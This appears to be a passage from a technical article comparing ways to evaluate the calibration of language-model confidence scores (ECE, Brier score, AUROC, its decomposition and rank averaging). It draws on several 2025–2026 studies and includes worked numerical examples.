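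In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about agreement. They collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions, ten per prompt, and judged agreement to be the best calibrated of four methods. Stated confidence had no meaningful relationship with correctness in any of the instruction-tuned models. The conclusions most likely differ because Müller and colleagues did not recalibrate the stated percentages, which clustered around a few high values.

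The other two methods also produced very narrow ranges of confidence. One asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "true", which was close to 1 for several models. The other multiplies the confidences of each word or word fragment, so its result approaches 0 as the answer gets longer. ECE is close to the model's error rate when every confidence is near 1, and close to its accuracy when every confidence is near 0. The first method therefore looks well calibrated on easy questions and the second on hard ones, although neither shows which answers are correct.

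Müller and colleagues illustrate this with two calibration plots from their own results. In one, accuracy clearly rises with confidence. In the other, accuracy and confidence have no meaningful relationship, but the ECE is lower and the AUROC is only slightly worse. They conclude that ECE should appear only alongside calibration plots and other metrics.

ECE can favor a method that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score usually reveals this if both methods rate the same answers. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right. One method reports 0.98 for all of them. Another reports 0.95 for 900 answers, of which 99% are right, and 0.50 for the other 100, of which 59% are right. ECE favors the first method (0.03 against 0.045), but the Brier score favors the second (0.035 against 0.048). The 100 answers that the second method rates at 0.50 include 41 of the 50 errors,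 and a person could check them.

### Accuracy and the Brier score across languages

The Brier score can be the misleading metric when accuracy varies. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on multiple-choice questions in many languages, using the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. For the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, they report that Chinese has the worst ECE of 15 languages but the second-best Brier score among the 14 other than English. The model answered only 23% of the Chinese questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing among four options.

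The table gives the results for six of the languages. The last column is the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the accuracy, minus the model's Brier score. A negative value means the model's confidences were worse than the constant forecast.

| Language | Accuracy | Reported ECE | Brier score | Gain over constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 0.046 | 0.176 | 0.061 |
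| Yoruba | 27% | 0.082 | 0.194 | 0.005 |
| Chinese | 23% | 0.419 | 0.196 | −0.018 |
| Spanish | 52% | 0.182 | 0.219 | 0.031 |
| German | 44% | 0.258 | 0.249 | −0.002 |
| Japanese | 43% | 0.284 | 0.273 | −0.028 |

Yoruba and Chinese have good Brier scores because the model gets about three quarters of the questions wrong in those languages, and a wrong answer given with low confidence adds little to the score. Compared with the constant forecast, Spanish is much better than either, and Chinese is the second worst of the six languages. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration metrics when accuracy is at or below chance. That seems too strict, since a model that guesses among four options and reports a confidence of 0.25 is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is important information for users.

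The Chinese ECE of 0.419 can't be a standard binned ECE, which weights each bin by its share of the predictions and can't exceed the average distance between confidence and outcome. The model's average confidence was 0.222 on the right Chinese answers and 0.236 on the wrong ones, which makes the average distance 0.36. A standard binned ECE also can't exceed the square root of the Brier score, but for the Mistral model in Bengali, the same study reports an ECE of 0.497 when the square root is 0.342. Counting every occupied bin equally, however few answers it contains, would produce values like these.

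With the standard weights, Chinese would probably not have the worst ECE. Its confidences barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.51), so its resolution was probably near zero, which would make its ECE at most about 0.13. The ECE for Japanese must be at least 0.19, because the average confidence there was 0.19 below the accuracy. The conflict between the two metrics in Chinese therefore seems to come partly from the ECE formula and partly from the low accuracy.

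The same study also compares confidence methods on identical answers. Zhou and colleagues found that, in most languages other than English, the probabilities computed from layers shortly before the last were better calibrated than the final ones. Their method, LACE, selects the layers with the lowest ECE for each language and averages their confidences. The final layer still determines the answer, so the outcomes don't change. These are the averages over languages for LLaMA-3:

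| Confidence method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.641 |
| LACE | 0.060 | 0.205 | 0.729 |
| LACE with temperature scaling | 0.043 | 0.197 | 0.734 |
| LACE with isotonic regression | 0.031 | 0.205 | 0.691 |

All three versions of LACE are far better than the final layer on every metric. But isotonic regression as the final step gives a better ECE, while temperature scaling gives a better Brier score. Isotonic regression maps many different confidences to the same value, which probably explains its lower AUROC. The two metrics disagree in the same way for LLaMA-3 and another model, Aya, on a second set of questions, though the Brier scores there differ by less than 0.004. For Aya on the first set, isotonic regression is better on both metrics. The doubt about the ECE formula applies to these ECE values too, but not to the Brier scores or the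 AUROC.

### Should a comparison of models control for accuracy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that differences in accuracy between models distort both metrics. Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 0.9, and one is right 50% of the time and the other 80%. Their ECEs are 0.4 and 0.1, and their Brier scores are 0.41 and 0.17, although they express confidence in the same way. More generally, Yang et al. prove that if two models have the same distribution of confidence on right answers and the same distribution on wrong ones, and both are overconfident in every bin, the more accurate model never has the higher ECE.

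In their data, the two metrics sometimes disagree before any adjustment. On 1,500 trivia questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was right 41% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter model 72% of the time. When confidence is measured by agreement among ten samples, the smaller model has the better ECE (0.089 against 0.117) and the larger one the better Brier score (0.171 against 0.179). Always forecasting a model's overall accuracy would give a Brier score of 0.243 for the smaller model and 0.203 for the larger. The smaller model's confidences improve on that forecast by 0.064 and the larger model's by 0.032, so the larger model's better Brier score comes entirely from its higher accuracy.

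To remove the influence of accuracy, Yang and colleagues propose three controlled comparisons:

- Instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered incorrectly.
- Distribution-aligned comparison keeps all the answers but reweights those of the more accurate model. If its accuracy is a and the other model's is b, each right answer gets the weight b/a and each wrong one (1 − b)/(1 − a), which lowers its weighted accuracy to b.
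- Candidate-aligned comparison pools the answers of both models and asks each model how confident it is in every answer in the pool.

The table shows the results for the same two Qwen models with stated confidence.

| Comparison | ECE, 7B | ECE, 72B | Brier, 7B | Brier, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.328 | 0.206 | 0.312 | 0.205 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 | 0.257 | 0.267 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 | 0.312 | 0.387 |
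| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 | 0.279 | 0.183 |

The larger model scores much better without any control and when both models rate the same answers. It scores slightly worse on the shared outcomes and clearly worse after reweighting.

Yang and colleagues tested eight pairs of models on five data sets with three confidence methods. Each pair was either a smaller and a larger model or the same model with less and more reasoning. The ranking reversed in 265 of 720 comparisons (37%). When they resampled the questions, 122 of these reversals persisted in at least 95% of the samples. Reversals were much rarer when the accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points. Larger gaps in accuracy tended to come with larger advantages in ECE (the two differences had a correlation of −0.67).

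But two of the three controls can make a well-calibrated model look bad. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9, of which 90% are right, and the other half 0.5, of which 50% are right. It is perfectly calibrated and 70% accurate. Reweighting its answers to an accuracy of 40% lowers the shares that are right to 72% and 22%, and raises its ECE from 0 to 0.24. It would then have a worse ECE than a model with 40% accuracy that is overconfident by 0.2 throughout. The reweighting assumes that a model's confidence in its right answers, and in its wrong ones, would stay the same if it were right less often, but a calibrated model would become less confident on harder questions.

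Keeping only the questions on which both models have the same outcome has a similar effect. For the two Qwen models, this leaves 1,003 of the 1,500 questions, on which both are about 60% accurate. Dropping the many questions that only the larger model got right lowers its accuracy from 72% and raises the smaller model's from 41%. The 60% accuracy therefore doesn't represent the answers that a user of either model would see.

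The disagreement is partly about what calibration means. For a user who sees a confidence of 0.9, the model that is right 80% of the time is better calibrated than the one that is right 50% of the time. Yang and colleagues want to measure how confident a model is when it is right and when it is wrong. AUROC already measures part of this without reweighting, since it depends only on how confidence is distributed among the right answers and among the wrong ones.

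Candidate-aligned comparison avoids the problem because both models rate the same answers with the same outcomes, so the uncertainty term in the Brier score cancels. Yang and colleagues treat this method only as a diagnostic and recommend reweighting as the default. Rating a pool of answers is a different task from rating one's own, since models may give higher confidence to their own answers, and a user of one model never sees the other model's answers.

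### Labels that are themselves probabilities

Both metrics can rank models wrongly if the outcome labels are poor. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) considers cases where the label is a probability, such as a radiologist's 70% confidence that a tumour is malignant or the output of a larger model that a smaller one learns to imitate. Analysts often convert such labels to 0 or 1 before computing ECE. Leznik instead replaces the observed frequency in each bin with the average label, so a model that reproduces every label gets an error of 0 whatever the sample size.

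In one simulation, the true probability was a known S-shaped function of one number. A model that reported this probability exactly had an ECE of 0.1151 against labels rounded to 0 or 1, whether there were 500 cases or 10,000. In the least predictable setting, ECE identified the better model only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

A small example shows how much depends on the labels. Half the cases have a true probability of 0.7 and half have 0.3. An honest forecaster reports these values and an exaggerating one reports 0.95 and 0.05. Ignoring sampling noise, the scores are:

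| Label | ECE, honest | ECE, exaggerating | Brier, honest | Brier, exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probability itself | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 1 or 0, drawn at random with that probability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.2725 |
| 1 if the probability is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.0025 |

ECE and the Brier score rank the forecasters the same way in every row. With rounded labels, both give the exaggerating forecaster the better score. The rounding causes this wrong ranking, so switching from ECE to a proper score would not help. With real outcomes, which are like the random draws in the second row, both give the honest forecaster the better score.

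Leznik also argues that ECE favours overconfidence even when outcomes are random, because a reported probability of 0.51 is always about 0.5 away from the outcome. This describes the absolute error for a single case, but ECE averages the outcomes within each bin before comparing them with the confidence. He acknowledges elsewhere that if outcomes are random draws, ECE approaches 0 for the correct model as the sample grows.

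His metric is also affected by any errors in its labels. If the radiologist is overconfident, a model that copies the radiologist gets a perfect score, and only biopsy results would reveal the problem. The metric is most useful when there is no later outcome to check against, for example when the label is the share of annotators who preferred one answer.

### Averaging ranks across metrics

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 21 ways of measuring the uncertainty of language models, using seven metrics that cover ranking (how well the scores separate right from wrong answers), calibration and coverage. It concluded that two methods based on agreement among samples, Deg and EigV, were best overall. Its survey of methods lists ranking as the way to evaluate both and doesn't mention calibration for either. Readers can't tell from the overall result whether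 a score of 0.8 from these methods means an 80% probability.

One common way to combine metrics is to rank the methods on each metric and average the ranks. If the metrics are ECE, the Brier score and the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, the running example gives:

| Method | Rank by ECE | Rank by maximum error | Rank by Brier score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
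| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

Method A, which gives every answer the same confidence, ties with the most informative method. Method C would rank first if the maximum error were left out, and Method A would rank first if the Kuiper metric were added. The ranking depends on how many of the chosen metrics measure only calibration. ECE and the maximum error overlap so much that using both nearly doubles the weight of calibration.

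Ranks also discard the size of the differences between methods. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, ECE and the Brier score rank the three methods in opposite orders, so all three have an average rank of 2. A third metric would then decide the winner. The maximum calibration error is a poor choice for this because the bins with the fewest predictions often determine it. A wrong answer with confidence 0.8 that is alone in its bin produces a gap of 0.8.

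Adding another method can change the order of the existing methods even though their scores stay the same. Suppose a fourth method has the worst ECE, the worst maximum error, and a Brier score of 0.22, which is between those of Methods B and A. Method A then drops to fourth on the Brier score, and its average rank becomes 2. Method C's average rank stays at 1.67, so it now ranks first.

### Calibration alone, a proper score alone, or the decomposition

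The argument for reporting calibration alone is that it answers a separate question. A user who reads "80%" wants to know whether such predictions are right 80% of the time, and the answer shouldn't depend on how difficult the questions are. Yang and colleagues similarly try to separate calibration from accuracy. A low calibration error also limits the loss from taking the confidences at face value, as explained earlier. The best evidence against reporting calibration alone comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who found that the method with the lowest ECE was the least useful for finding errors. Choosing methods by ECE would also give developers an incentive to make confidences less informative.

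Reporting only a proper score removes that incentive when the answers are fixed, and it requires no bins. But the score doesn't show whether a method needs recalibration or lacks information. Leznik similarly objects that the Brier score gives a single total without the detail of a reliability diagram. If each model rates its own answers, a proper score also rewards accuracy. Someone choosing a model may want that, but accuracy is easy to report separately.

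Ghosh and colleagues report the decomposition together with ECE and the Brier score, so readers can see why the two metrics rank methods differently. The decomposition also helps in choosing between confidence methods, because recalibration can fix poor reliability but not poor resolution. However, its terms depend on bins or a fitted curve, and readers still have to decide how to weigh them.

Resolution isn't directly comparable across models either, because it can't exceed the uncertainty term, which depends on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time has a resolution of at most 0.0475, even if its confidences identify every error. Agreement among samples had a resolution of 0.064 in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, where only 28% of the answers were right. Dividing resolution by uncertainty gives a scale from 0 to 1, on which the model that identifies every error gets 1 and agreement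 among samples gets about 0.32.
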